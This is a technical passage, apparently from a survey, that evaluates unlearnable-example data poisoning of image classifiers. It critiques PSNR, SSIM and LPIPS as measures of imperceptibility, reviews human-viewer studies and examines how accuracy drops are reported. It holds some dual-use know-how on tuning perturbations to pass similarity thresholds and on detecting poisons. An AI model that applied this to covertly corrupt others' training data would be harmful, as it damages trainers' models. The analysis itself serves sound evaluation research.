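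NTGA and PIL have the same PSNR and both use nearly the whole budget, but their SSIM differs, which a norm would not show. Liu and colleagues write that nearly all the methods they compare fall well within the limits of 30 dB for PSNR and 0.95 for SSIM. But their own method, PIL, is right at the SSIM limit, and the PSNR limit excludes nothing at this budget, as shown above.

These two poisons also have a higher SSIM than the averages for test-time attacks with the same limit, but they may not be harder to see. The same noise would probably score higher on CIFAR-10 just because the images are so small. An 11 × 11 pixel window covers a third of a CIFAR-10 image's width and usually includes the outline of an object, which raises the variance. In an image 256 pixels wide, many windows contain only sky, skin or wall.

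*Semantic Deep Hiding* cites its PSNR as evidence that its changes are less visible. Its PSNR is 0.39 dB higher than TAP's, which means its root-mean-square change is about 4% smaller. A viewer is unlikely to notice that difference in size alone, since the pattern of the changes surely matters more. The PSNR of 23.59 dB reported for LSP is impossible within 8/255, and LSP's published limit of 6/255 on the root-mean-square change guarantees at least 32.6 dB. The LSP images in this comparison must have carried changes nearly three times as large as that limit allows, so their poor score reflects the chosen strength more than the method.

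A high score is also of little use if the poison barely works. TensorClog (2019) makes a network's gradients very small so that training stalls, and its objective includes keeping SSIM high. According to the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), it reached an SSIM of 0.9905 while raising test error by 272%. But another survey, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), notes that it works only when the trainer uses a fixed feature extractor that the data owner knows, and has only mild success even then. *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) adapted TensorClog's objective to networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. With perturbations limited to 8/255, it lowered accuracy only from 93.16% to 84.24%.

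### What a visibility penalty costs

The same paper directly tests the trade-off between visibility and damage. The main method of Fowl and colleagues chooses perturbations so that each training step on the altered images pushes the network towards worse performance on clean ones. They added a penalty for visible change to this objective and tried three kinds, which penalised the L2 norm of the perturbation, low SSIM, and total variation (the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels). All versions also kept the perturbation within 8/255. They trained ResNet-18 on each version of CIFAR-10 and tested it on clean images.

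| Penalty | Clean accuracy | Accuracy drop from 93.16% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.82% | 48.3 points |
| SSIM | 51.09% | 42.1 points |
| Total variation | 53.39% | 39.8 points |
| L2 norm | 69.8% | 23.4 points |

Fowl and colleagues report that every penalty made the perturbation less visible and the poison weaker, and that an owner can choose between the two by adjusting the penalty's strength. The SSIM penalty seems to offer the best tradeoff, since it reduced the damage by about 6 points, compared with 25 for the L2 penalty. A plausible reason is that an L2 penalty discourages changes equally across the image, while an SSIM penalty mostly discourages them in smooth areas, so the owner can still change textured ones.

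However, the experiment cannot confirm that explanation, because the paper gives neither the penalty strengths nor the similarity scores of the resulting images. A weak SSIM penalty and a strong L2 penalty would produce the same pattern of accuracies. The comparison would be fair if both penalties left the changes equally noticeable to viewers, but one example image for each penalty is not enough to show that.

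The 6-point rise in accuracy with the SSIM penalty is also smaller than the variation within the paper. Without any penalty, the method leaves 44.82% accuracy in the penalty experiment but 36.83% in another experiment with the same dataset, network and limit, a difference of 8 points. The effect of the L2 penalty is too large for such variation to explain, but the effect of the SSIM penalty could be anywhere from negligible to about twice the reported figure.

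### Choices that change the score

Two papers can report SSIM for identical images and get different numbers, because the score depends on several settings that papers often leave out.

SSIM depends on the size of its window relative to the picture. Brightening the left half of a mid-grey picture by 8 steps and darkening the right half by 8 leaves an easily visible seam down the middle, but only windows that straddle the seam score badly. On a picture 32 pixels wide, SSIM is about 0.80 with 11-pixel windows and 0.90 with 7-pixel windows (counting all pixels in a window equally). On a picture 224 pixels wide, 11-pixel windows give about 0.98 because few of them touch the seam, even though the two pictures look the same at the same display size.

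Computing SSIM over the whole image instead of in small windows makes a larger difference. Guo and colleagues define the averages and variances in the formula as those of the whole input images. Suppose a picture is half flat and half textured, with the same average brightness in both halves and a standard deviation of 40 in the textured half. Under random noise of 8 steps, small windows give an average SSIM of 0.73, while a single window over the whole picture gives 0.96. The single window scores higher because the texture in one half offsets the noise in the flat half, even though it doesn't make that noise harder to see.

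SSIM also depends on the constants in its formula. Guo and colleagues state them as 0.01 and 0.03, which are the usual multipliers before they are scaled by the pixel range and squared. If a program used those numbers directly on pixel values from 0 to 1, noise of 8/255 in a flat patch would score 0.97 instead of 0.48.

Many programs convert images to greyscale before computing SSIM, while others score red, green and blue separately and take the average. Suppose an owner perturbs a flat grey patch by raising red 8 steps and lowering green 4 at a random half of the pixels, then doing the reverse at the other half. These changes almost cancel in greyscale, so the patch's SSIM is 1.00 there, compared with about 0.75 when the channels are scored separately.

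Some protective methods change an image's colours. *Anti-I2V* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) alters photographs to stop others from animating them with video generators. One step converts the image to a colour space that separates lightness from colour, then perturbs only the two colour channels. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues argue that people notice such changes less. They may be right, but greyscale SSIM could not provide evidence for this, because it would hardly register the changes even if they were obvious to a viewer.

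LPIPS also has settings, chiefly the choice of network, and it behaves differently on very small images. AlexNet shrinks its input so quickly that three of the five layers LPIPS uses have only one spatial position for a CIFAR-10 image, unless the experimenter enlarges the image first. Khanmohammadi and colleagues report using AlexNet for LPIPS and separate colour channels for SSIM, so others can at least repeat their measurement.

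### Thresholds, and methods that optimise the score

No agreed value of any of these scores separates visible from invisible changes, and the thresholds in use contradict one another. Under the limits that Liu and colleagues cite, the average test-time attack at 8/255 meets the PSNR limit but not the SSIM limit. A high-quality JPEG meets the SSIM limit, while a two-pixel crop does not.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, use quite different limits for a poison called DUNE. Part of it is a colour shift, which adds one fixed amount each to the red, green and blue values of every picture in a class. An automatic search chooses the amounts, and a penalty in its objective applies when similarity drops too far:

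$$\max(0,\,20-\text{PSNR}) + \max(0,\,0.80-\text{SSIM}) + \max(0,\,\text{LPIPS}-0.03)$$

Wang and colleagues say they set the three limits empirically. A PSNR limit of 20 dB allows a root-mean-square change of 25.5 steps, more than three times what 30 dB allows. The SSIM limit is also looser than the 0.95 level, and it hardly restricts a uniform colour shift, since shifting mid-grey by 25 steps still scores 0.98. But the LPIPS limit of 0.03 is stricter, because ordinary perturbations of 8/255 have average scores above it.

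These limits are also enforced only as penalties, and their units differ. Missing the PSNR limit by 1 dB adds 1 to the objective, while an LPIPS of 0.40, the RAID average at 32/255, adds only 0.37. The search can therefore exceed the LPIPS limit, the strictest of the three, for a small penalty if doing so makes the poison more effective.

DUNE then adds ordinary noise of up to 8/255 to the colour-shifted image, and the penalty does not cover the combined change. A ResNet-18 trained on JPEG-compressed copies of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images recovered to 80.65% accuracy when the colour shift was left out, compared with 31.18% for the full method. Most of the methods in Wang and colleagues' comparison had to keep their whole change within 8/255 or a similarly small limit.

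Optimising a similarity score also makes it weaker evidence that a perturbation is imperceptible. A method that searches for perturbations with a high SSIM will tend to find changes that the formula barely penalises, such as even tints or noise beside sharp edges, whether or not people notice them. Optimising LPIPS causes the same problem. Checking such a method requires a measure that was not used to make the images, and preferably people looking at them.

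## What have tests with human viewers found?

"Imperceptible" can mean that viewers can't tell a poisoned picture from the original when they have both, that they see nothing wrong with the poisoned picture when they have only that one, or that they notice the change and don't mind it. Faint grain in a blue sky is easy to see beside the original, but people who see only the grainy version may blame the camera, and many won't care.

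The visual quality a data owner needs depends on who will look at the pictures. Strangers on the web never see the originals, so the published picture only has to look normal to them. An artist who uses Glaze or Nightshade, tools that alter artworks to interfere with image generators, has the original and probably cares most whether the altered work is still good enough to publish. Research on image compression distinguishes perceiving a change from accepting it. For example, Allen's thesis on compressed photographs investigated a threshold for each.

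The strictest test for a single picture is to compare it with the original. People who can't find a change with the original in front of them are unlikely to find it without the original. But a change that people notice in this comparison could still go unnoticed on a web page.

### How to test whether a change is visible

In a forced-choice test, the viewer must pick one of a fixed set of answers, even when unsure. The experimenter might show an original and an altered copy in random order and ask which is altered. Someone who sees no difference will be right half the time, so a score near 50% means the change is invisible under those conditions.

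A just-noticeable difference is the smallest change that a viewer reliably detects. When viewers choose between two pictures, "reliably" often means choosing correctly 75% of the time, halfway between chance (50%) and a perfect score. This threshold varies between people and between pictures, so experimenters usually report a median, or the share of viewers who notice a given change.

In some tests, viewers say only whether two pictures are the same or different. Cautious viewers answer "same" whenever they are in doubt, and others imagine differences. The experimenter therefore has to include identical pairs to learn how often viewers call them different.

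### How visible is a change of 8/255?

The best-known studies used test-time adversarial examples or simple artificial changes rather than images from unlearnable datasets. They still test the usual perturbation budget, which comes from research on adversarial examples.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, ran a same-or-different test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Viewers saw one picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then the other picture for a second. The pictures were ImageNet photographs and adversarial versions of them. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. These are the shares of pairs that viewers called different:

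| Attack | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity limit of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 limit | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Small local shifts of the image | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |

Viewers also called 4.1% of identical pairs different. If they answered "different" equally often when they saw no change in an altered pair, they noticed about 3% of the changes at 2/255, 7% at 4/255 and 36% at 8/255. The usual budget of 8/255 is therefore well above the level at which changes start to show, even in a one-second look. Changes at half that budget are much closer to imperceptible.

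People notice more when they have more time. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) let viewers find their own just-noticeable differences. Each viewer started with a clean 299-by-299-pixel photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change step by step until they could just see it. They could also go back to the original. The study enrolled 68 people through Mechanical Turk and kept the 42 who passed all four checks, in which a picture suddenly became very noisy at a known step.

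Two of the changes were adversarial. One came from the fast gradient sign method, an attack that moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount. The median viewer noticed it on the panda when the changes added up to 1,068,581 intensity levels over 268,203 values, or about 4/255 per value. The other came from projected gradient descent, which builds up its noise over many small updates. The median viewer noticed that noise on the macaw at an L2 norm of about 1,049, a root-mean-square change of about 2 levels per value.

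These results also suggest that the 30 dB limit for PSNR that Liu and colleagues cite is too low. The noise became visible at about 36 dB in the panda picture and about 42 dB in the macaw picture, so a picture can score well above that limit and still look altered to an attentive viewer.

The difference in procedure probably explains much of the gap between the studies. In the arrow-key test, the altered picture replaced the previous one in the same place, and a small change is easy to catch as it happens. In the other test, the blank screen hid the moment of change, and one second left little time to search. The viewers in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training*, who spotted changes of 8/255 more than 80% of the time, also did much better than those in the one-second test. None of the three results supports the claim that people cannot see a change of 8/255, though they differ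 on how many people will.

### Do norms and similarity scores agree with viewers?

Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers on adversarial attacks and found that 27, each with over 100 citations, measured their changes with norms. About half of the 27 did so because other papers had. Another 20% assumed without evidence that norms match human perception.

Mahmood Sharif, Lujo Bauer and Michael Reiter ran an early test of that assumption in 2018. They showed people thumbnails from MNIST and CIFAR-10, altered in different ways but equally far from the original in the L0, L2 or L-infinity norm. People could classify two such thumbnails differently, so changes of equal norm need not leave a picture equally recognisable. But as Sen and colleagues point out, people notice changes far too small to alter what they think the picture shows, so the experiment provides little evidence about visibility.

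Their own experiment can rule out every p-norm at once. Suppose a change moves $s$ pixel values by $a$ steps each. Its p-norm is then

$$\|\delta\|_p = a\,s^{1/p},$$

which depends only on $a$ and $s$. If any p-norm matched human perception, viewers would notice two changes with the same $s$ at the same $a$. Sen and colleagues therefore designed changes that raised dark values and lowered light ones by equal amounts, in different parts of the picture. The last column gives the size at which the median viewer noticed each one.

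| Picture | Where the values change | Number of values | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Red only, scattered pixels | 288 | 62 |
| Cat | Red only, around the eyes | 288 | 37 |
| Panda | Red only, scattered pixels | 288 | 57.5 |
| Panda | All three colours, scattered pixels | 288 | 31 |
| Panda | All three colours, central square | 30,603 | 6 |
| Panda | All three colours, whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 |

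In a picture of a cat, viewers noticed changes around the eyes much sooner than the same number of changes scattered over the picture. They were also more sensitive when all three colour channels of a pixel changed together. No p-norm can account for either result.

The last two rows are even harder to reconcile with p-norms. Changing the whole panda was harder to notice than changing a square in the middle of it, though it altered almost nine times as many values. Every p-norm implies that viewers should notice a change to the larger area at the same size of change or a smaller one. Sen and colleagues suspect that viewers noticed the edge of the square. The tinted tiles of the Regions-4 poison also have edges, so they may be easier to see than an even tint of the same strength.

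The same study tested several alternatives. A good measure should give roughly the same distance for every just-noticeable change to a picture, whatever the kind of change. SSIM, earth mover's distance (which compares the overall distributions of pixel values) and a distance between the features of a deep network all failed this test. The 3-norm, which almost nobody uses, varied least, but it still varied a lot.

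Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) were more positive about similarity scores in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*. They applied six attacks at five strengths to 12 ImageNet photographs, producing 360 altered pictures. Eighteen people rated each one beside its original in a laboratory with controlled lighting. The scale ran from 1 (very annoying) through 4 (perceptible, but not annoying) to 5 (imperceptible), so it measured both whether viewers saw the change and whether they objected to it.

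The study then compared the average ratings with 15 image-quality metrics and three norms. A rank correlation of 1 means that a measure ranks the pictures in the same order as the viewers did (ignoring whether a high or low score is better).

| Measure | Rank correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| MAD, the best of the 15 metrics | 0.973 |
| PSNR | 0.958 |
| L2 norm | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.939 |
| L0 norm | 0.915 |
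| L-infinity norm | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that norms are unsuitable and that quality metrics are a solid alternative, but their results only partly support this. The L2 norm ordered the pictures better than 13 of the 15 metrics, including SSIM, and exactly as well as PSNR, its decibel version. PSNR scores higher on a different measure of correlation (0.962 against 0.914), but that measure first fits a curve to the ratings, and the difference can only come from how well the curve fits each scale.

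The L-infinity norm, which most poisoning papers cite, did badly. One likely reason is that some of the attacks don't limit it, so a single large change can give an otherwise faint perturbation a high norm. The norm is also the same for all poisons that use the full 8/255, so it can't rank them.

Laidlaw and colleagues found the strongest support for LPIPS. They computed the average LPIPS distance for each attack at each strength and compared it with the share of image pairs that viewers called different. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS matched the viewers' answers better than the L2 norm did.

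Asking people to compare pictures directly gives more evidence against relying on norms. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) showed 20 students and researchers sets of up to 20 altered versions of small photographs and traffic signs, and asked them to pick the five closest to the original. People largely agreed with each other, but their choices could differ from the versions closest under the L1 norm, so individual taste alone doesn't explain the mismatch.

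### Why the verdicts on SSIM and LPIPS differ

SSIM did well in one study and badly in another mainly because the studies tested it on different tasks. Fezza and colleagues used images that ranged from apparently untouched to badly damaged, and all the damage came from gradient-based attacks. Both SSIM and viewers' ratings fall as this kind of noise gets stronger, so a high correlation is fairly easy to get. The original test of SSIM was similar. *Image Quality Assessment* (Wang, 2004) compared it with people's ratings of 344 photographs compressed with JPEG or JPEG2000.

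Sen and colleagues tested SSIM on a harder task. Every change in their analysis was barely visible, so there were no ruined pictures that would be easy to rank. The changes ranged from a few dots to noise to a slight loss of contrast across the whole picture. SSIM gave significantly different scores to adversarial noise and to the loss of contrast, although viewers had found both just noticeable. This is consistent with SSIM's tendency to penalise smooth changes only lightly.

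The conflict over LPIPS is partly a matter of definition, because Sen and colleagues measured distances in the last hidden layer of Inception V3 rather than LPIPS. Inception V3 was also the network their adversarial noise was designed to fool. On the macaw, just-noticeable noise from projected gradient descent had a median distance of 13.6, compared with 1.8 for just-noticeable red dots. The noise was large by this measure because the attack had worked on that network, an effect viewers couldn't see. LPIPS uses several layers, and Laidlaw and colleagues got their best result from AlexNet, which was not the network under attack.

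The correlation of 0.94 is also between averages for 21 groups of pictures, one for each of seven attacks at three strengths. It does not measure how well LPIPS predicts whether people will notice the change in a single picture. The correlation for single pictures is probably lower, because averaging removes most of the differences between pictures.

LPIPS also appears to be a weaker measure of visibility when an attacker optimizes against it. Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks that disrupt a classifier as much as possible within a fixed LPIPS limit. At the medium limit, viewers noticed 27% of the changes from one attack and 9% of those from the other. At the highest limit, they noticed 45% and 25%. The same LPIPS limit therefore permits changes of quite different visibility, unless the less visible attack stayed well below the limit.

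For poisons, these scores are safest for comparing different settings of the same method. If lowering the budget of EM noise from 8/255 to 4/255 raises SSIM, viewers will very likely agree that the pictures look better. Comparing different methods, such as EM noise, a class-wise blur and a colour shift, is riskier because it is closer to the task on which SSIM failed.

### The 4% threshold for SSIM

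*Adversarial Embedding* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2019) states that people cannot perceive an SSIM loss below 4% (an SSIM above 0.96) and may begin to notice small changes between 4% and 8% (an SSIM of 0.92 to 0.96). Changes that lower SSIM below 0.92 are therefore probably noticeable.

Ghamizi and colleagues use adversarial perturbations to hide messages in CIFAR-10 images. To argue that people won't notice the changes, they rely on this threshold, which they did not measure, rather than on tests with viewers. Their images lost 6.0% for one message and 9.0% for another, which is in or above the doubtful range, yet they conclude that the changes remain acceptable.

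The threshold comes from Flynn, Ward and colleagues (2013), in *Image Quality Assessment Using the SSIM and the Just Noticeable Difference Paradigm*, which they describe as a web-based pilot experiment. They distorted reference images and looked for the SSIM at which people begin to notice the distortion. Viewers in a web experiment normally choose their own screen, viewing distance and lighting, so the result is a rough guide at best. The study also predates nearly all research on adversarial images, let alone unlearnable datasets.

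If the threshold is taken at face value, people may notice perturbations at the usual budget of 8/255. The test-time attacks in the previous section used that budget and reduced SSIM by 11% and 15% on average, well past the threshold. The published averages for poisons on CIFAR-10 are more mixed. NTGA reduces SSIM by 2%, which would be invisible, PIL by 5%, and CUDA, whose blur is much larger than 8/255, by 20%.

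The earlier formula for random noise shows that the loss is greater in flatter parts of a picture. To keep the loss below 4% with noise of 8 steps, a patch must have a standard deviation of at least 27, which means fairly busy texture. The minimum is about 13 for noise of 4 steps and about 4 for noise of 2 steps. A perfectly flat patch loses 6% even with noise of 2 steps. This fits the human tests reasonably well, since viewers noticed many changes at 8/255 and few at 2/255.

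But the threshold is too lenient for smooth changes. It would classify a 25-step brightening of a mid-grey patch as invisible, although the median viewer in the arrow-key test noticed a smooth change to the whole panda at 9.5 steps. A method such as DUNE, which shifts the colours of every picture in a class, could therefore meet the 4% threshold even if viewers could easily see the change beside the original.

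### From adversarial examples to poisoned images

These findings apply most directly to TAP, because its poisons are adversarial examples used as training data. EM, REM and NTGA also use gradients to build their noise within the same L-infinity limit, so viewers may respond to it similarly, but the shared limit alone doesn't guarantee this. The findings apply less to LSP, AR and class-wise blur, whose patterns are produced by quite different methods.

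Image size is another obstacle, because most experiments on unlearnable datasets use tiny CIFAR-10 photographs, while the visibility tests used larger ones from ImageNet. A viewer has to enlarge a CIFAR-10 image to see much in it, and this turns pixel-sized noise into visible blocks. The experiments with small images asked people to classify them or pick the closest ones, but did not ask whether the change was visible.

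The tests also showed viewers the original, which most people who come across a published photograph won't have. The owner usually wants to know whether those people would notice anything wrong. An experimenter could test this by mixing poisoned photographs with clean ones, showing them one at a time, and asking viewers whether each has something wrong with it. Some of the clean ones should have ordinary JPEG compression, since people who browse the web are used to it.

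### Looking at the whole dataset

A trainer has one advantage over the viewers in these tests, which is thousands of pictures with the same label. This makes it possible to find a class-wise perturbation that nobody could see in any single picture. If every picture in a class carries the same perturbation $\delta$, the average of $n$ of them is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i+\delta) = \bar{x}+\delta,$$

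where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the clean pictures. The photographs blur together, but the perturbation keeps its full strength.

In CIFAR-10, pixel values have a standard deviation of about 63 steps. Averaging 100 pictures reduces this random variation to about 6 steps, slightly less than a perturbation of 8. Averaging all 5,000 pictures of a class reduces it to about 0.9. The photographs then merge into a blur, and a pattern that jumps by 16 steps from pixel to pixel will stand out sharply against it, especially after the trainer increases the contrast.

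How well this works depends on the poison:

- Class-wise random noise shows up clearly, and so does the altered pixel in OPS.
- A smooth tint is harder to recognise, because the average photograph is smooth as well and the trainer has no clean average for comparison.
- CUDA's blur largely disappears, since averaging blurred pictures gives nearly the same result as blurring their average, which was blurry to begin with.
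- Independent sample-wise noise cancels out. With 5,000 pictures, changes of 8 steps shrink to about 0.1. If the perturbations in a class have something in common, however, the average will keep that part.

Software can also find poisons that survive averaging. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, train a very simple two-layer network on the suspect dataset and measure how much of it the network can fit. The network reached 57% training accuracy on clean CIFAR-10, because real photographs are too hard for it, and between 97.5% and 99.98% on six poisoned versions, including sample-wise EM and REM, because the shortcuts are easy. They flag any dataset above 70%. The test works only on whole datasets and cannot pick out individual poisoned pictures. It also failed on EM when the trainer used strong random cropping and colour changes, because the network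 then fitted only about 27% of both the clean and the poisoned images. A poison can be invisible to people and still easy for a trainer to detect with a small network and no clean copies of the pictures.

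## What does a fall in clean test accuracy measure?

Similarity scores compare two images, while the accuracy drop compares two trained networks of the same design. Written as a formula, it is

$$\Delta = \text{Acc}(f_{\theta_c}, D_{\text{test}}) - \text{Acc}(f_{\theta_u}, D_{\text{test}})$$

Here $\theta_c$ is the network's parameters after training on clean data, and $\theta_u$ is its parameters after training on the unlearnable dataset. $\text{Acc}$ is the share of images a network classifies correctly, and $D_{\text{test}}$ is a set of unperturbed images not used to train either network.

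Li and colleagues describe this comparison correctly in words, but their survey prints a different formula:

$$\Delta \text{Acc} = \text{Acc}(f_{\theta^*}, D) - \text{Acc}(f_{\theta^*}, D_{\text{test}})$$

This formula uses one symbol, $f_{\theta^*}$, for both networks and evaluates it on the clean training set $D$ and the test set. Taken literally, it gives the gap between a single network's accuracy on the two sets, which measures overfitting. It would show almost no drop for some of the strongest poisons. Fowl and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on an untargeted version of TAP, which pushes each image away from its own class without choosing a new one. The network classified 6.16% of the clean training images and 6.25% of the test images correctly. The printed formula gives a drop of about −0.1 points, but test accuracy was 88 points lower than with clean training.

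Li and colleagues also call the result a "relative drop", although the formula is a plain difference. The term can confuse readers when papers report drops as percentages. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports an accuracy drop of over 70% when accuracy falls from 95.12% to 28.12%. That is a drop of 67 percentage points, or 70% of the starting value. The drops below are all in percentage points.

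### What has to stay the same

The drop in clean test accuracy isolates the effect of the perturbations only if the training runs on clean and poisoned data are otherwise identical. Drops from different papers are comparable only if the papers also used the same setup.

The fall in accuracy depends heavily on the choice of network. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) compares six networks, from a linear classifier to ResNet-18, on clean CIFAR-10 and on a version poisoned with EM.

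| Network | Accuracy after clean data | Accuracy after EM | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 39.13% | 32.09% | 7.04 |
| Two-layer network | 56.15% | 32.50% | 23.65 |
| Three-layer network | 62.41% | 29.63% | 32.78 |
| LeNet-5 | 80.68% | 26.30% | 54.38 |
| VGG-11 | 91.44% | 26.34% | 65.10 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.45% | 24.17% | 70.28 |

Accuracy drops ten times as much for ResNet-18 as for the linear classifier, but their accuracies after EM differ by only 8 points. Most of the difference in the drop comes from accuracy before EM, which was lower for the weaker networks.

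Changing the network can also change which poison looks stronger. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained ResNet-18, TAP reduced accuracy to 7.96% and EM reduced it to 24.56%. With a vision transformer, which splits an image into small patches and relates them to one another, TAP reduced accuracy to 31.33% and EM reduced it to 25.39%.

Data augmentation reverses the ranking of the same two poisons. Liu and colleagues found that without augmentation, test accuracy was 35.90% after training on TAP and 21.43% after training on EM. With random flips and crops, it was 19.11% for TAP and 24.82% for EM. The flips and crops also raised accuracy after training on clean images by 7.5 points, so an experimenter who augmented only the clean images would overstate the drop caused by the poison by that much.

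Papers also train for different numbers of epochs, or passes through the training data. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used 60 and Liu and colleagues used 100, and they penalised large parameters to different degrees. A ResNet-18 trained on data poisoned with NTGA reached 40.78% test accuracy in the first paper and 30.22% in the second. EM, REM and LSP are within 2.5 points of each other in both papers but in reverse order, so differences this small are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

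Clean test accuracy varies with the training seed, which sets the network's initial parameters and the order of the images, and with the random starting point of the noise. Across training seeds, Fowl and colleagues report a spread of only 0.17 points around their 6.25% accuracy, but a poison they made with a different attack left accuracy at 48.40% with a spread of 3.24 points. They also found that different starting points made some untargeted poisons much weaker than others, and the untargeted figures they quote are for one of the better ones. A data owner with the clean images could also make several poisons and keep the best, but the quoted figures are still a best case, and an owner who made only one poison might do worse.

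Tuning is harder to hold fixed. Experimenters usually train on the poisoned data with an unchanged recipe that works well on clean data, but a trainer who got poor results would probably try other settings. In a fair comparison, experimenters tune both networks the same amount and state which images they used to choose the settings.

### As close to chance as possible, or as low as possible?

Researchers also disagree about what accuracy a perfect poison would leave. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues sort earlier papers by two criteria. The first is accuracy as close as possible to random guessing, which is the goal for EM (Huang and colleagues), REM (Fu and colleagues), LSP (Yu and colleagues) and OPS. The second is accuracy as low as possible, which is the goal for TAP (Fowl and colleagues), NTGA (Yuan and Wu), AR, TensorClog and *Self-Ensemble Protection* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022),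 a method that builds its perturbations from snapshots of one network saved during training.

A network that has learned nothing about the images can only guess, so a poison that prevents all learning should reduce test accuracy to chance level, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues prefer chance level as the criterion because a network with very low accuracy may still have learned useful features. They extend it to partly poisoned datasets, where the network should do as well as one trained on only the clean images.

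The case for minimum accuracy follows from the two-level problem, in which the owner maximises the loss on clean test images. Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, while giving the correct class a probability of only 1% gives a loss of about 4.6. Confident wrong answers therefore meet the objective better than guesses do. Liu and colleagues state the same maximisation as their goal, so their formal objective does not match the criterion they use to judge the results.

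The two criteria can rank the same results differently. Among the eleven poisons that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested on ResNet-18, TAP ranks first by minimum accuracy (7.96%) but third by closeness to chance, behind class-wise random noise (10.03%) and Regions-4 (10.32%).

The choice hardly matters to some owners. Chen and colleagues consider a company that wants to stop competitors from training good models on its data, and a model with 8% accuracy is as useless to a competitor as one with 10%. The choice matters more to an owner who wants nobody to extract information from the photographs, because a network generally has to learn something about them to score below chance.

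### What accuracy below chance means

Dividing the drop by the distance from clean accuracy to chance level puts results on a common scale:

$$R = \frac{A_c - A_u}{A_c - 1/K}$$

Here $A_c$ is accuracy after clean training, $A_u$ is accuracy after training on the poison, and $K$ is the number of equally frequent classes. A value of 0 means the poison did nothing, and 1 means it reduced the network to guessing. These are the values for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using the accuracies from Sandoval-Segura and colleagues:

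| Training data | Clean test accuracy | Drop | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.37% | 0 | 0 |
| EM | 24.56% | 69.81 | 0.83 |
| TAP | 7.96% | 86.41 | 1.02 |

This scale makes it easier to compare datasets. PIL lowers ResNet-18's accuracy by 79 points on CIFAR-10 and by 64 points on a hundred ImageNet classes, but $R$ is nearly the same, at 0.97 and 0.98, because the clean network had less accuracy to lose on ImageNet. $R$ still depends on architecture. For EM in the six-network comparison, it rises from 0.24 for the linear classifier to 0.83 for ResNet-18.

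TAP's value is above 1 because its accuracy is below chance. Bad luck can't plausibly explain this. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so the standard error of a guesser's accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{10{,}000}} = 0.003,$$

or 0.3 percentage points. TAP's 7.96% is 2.04 points below chance, which is nearly seven standard errors. To avoid the right answer this often, the network must be responding to something in the pictures that is related to their true class.

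For example, suppose a network has to tell cats from dogs and gets every picture wrong. Random guessing would get about half of them right. To be wrong every time, the network must separate cats from dogs perfectly and give each the other's label, so swapping its answers would give a perfect classifier. If the clean network scored 100%, $R$ would be 2. By the minimum-accuracy criterion this is the best possible poison, even though the network has learned the whole task.

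With ten classes, the score alone supports a weaker conclusion, because a network would also get 7.96% if it guessed at random on about 80% of the images and got the other 20% wrong. A confusion matrix, which counts how often a network gives each answer for each true class, helps show how systematic the errors are. Fowl and colleagues made one for a targeted poison and found that the trained network confused exactly the classes that the attack had paired, which supports their view that the perturbations contain real features of the wrong class.

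Chen and colleagues paired each CIFAR-10 class with the one five places later in the list, so that airplanes went with dogs and cats with ships. A ResNet-18 trained on their poisoned data had a clean test accuracy of 4.73%. It tended to label clean images as the paired class, and it predicted one class much more often than the others.

Fowl and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by changing only the labels. They took the untargeted poison that had reduced test accuracy to 6.25% and replaced each image's label with the prediction of the network used to make the poison. A ResNet-18 trained on the relabelled images reached 76% to 79% accuracy, depending on whether each label was a single class or a set of probabilities. The perturbed images therefore contained plenty of useful information, but their original labels did not match it.

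The new labels could themselves have passed on knowledge from the first network. To check this, Fowl and colleagues used that network to label photographs of house numbers with CIFAR-10 classes, then trained a new ResNet-18 on them. It reached 30% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the labels explain part of the recovery but not most of it. A trainer could not normally relabel the poisoned images this way, because it requires the network that made the poison. However, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used some clean images to recover useful features from a network trained on TAP.

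Low accuracy is harder to interpret when the owner poisons only some classes. Chen and colleagues report 0.00% accuracy on ten protected ImageNet classes, but the other 90 classes in the training set were clean. A network can score zero on the protected classes by never choosing their labels, which requires no knowledge of the images' content.

Accuracy at chance level doesn't prove that a network has learned nothing. A network that recognised every airplane and misclassified everything else would score exactly 10% on CIFAR-10, and so would one that called every picture an airplane. Chen and colleagues left one class clean and added its features to the other nine, and the network then put all the test images in the clean class.

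Chance level is less clear when some classes are more common than others. PIL left ResNet-18 with 15.94% accuracy on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, compared with 10% for uniform random guessing. The network may have answered "2" every time, which would give the same score because 4,149 of the 26,032 test images show a 2. A confusion matrix would show whether it did.

### Did the network learn the noise?

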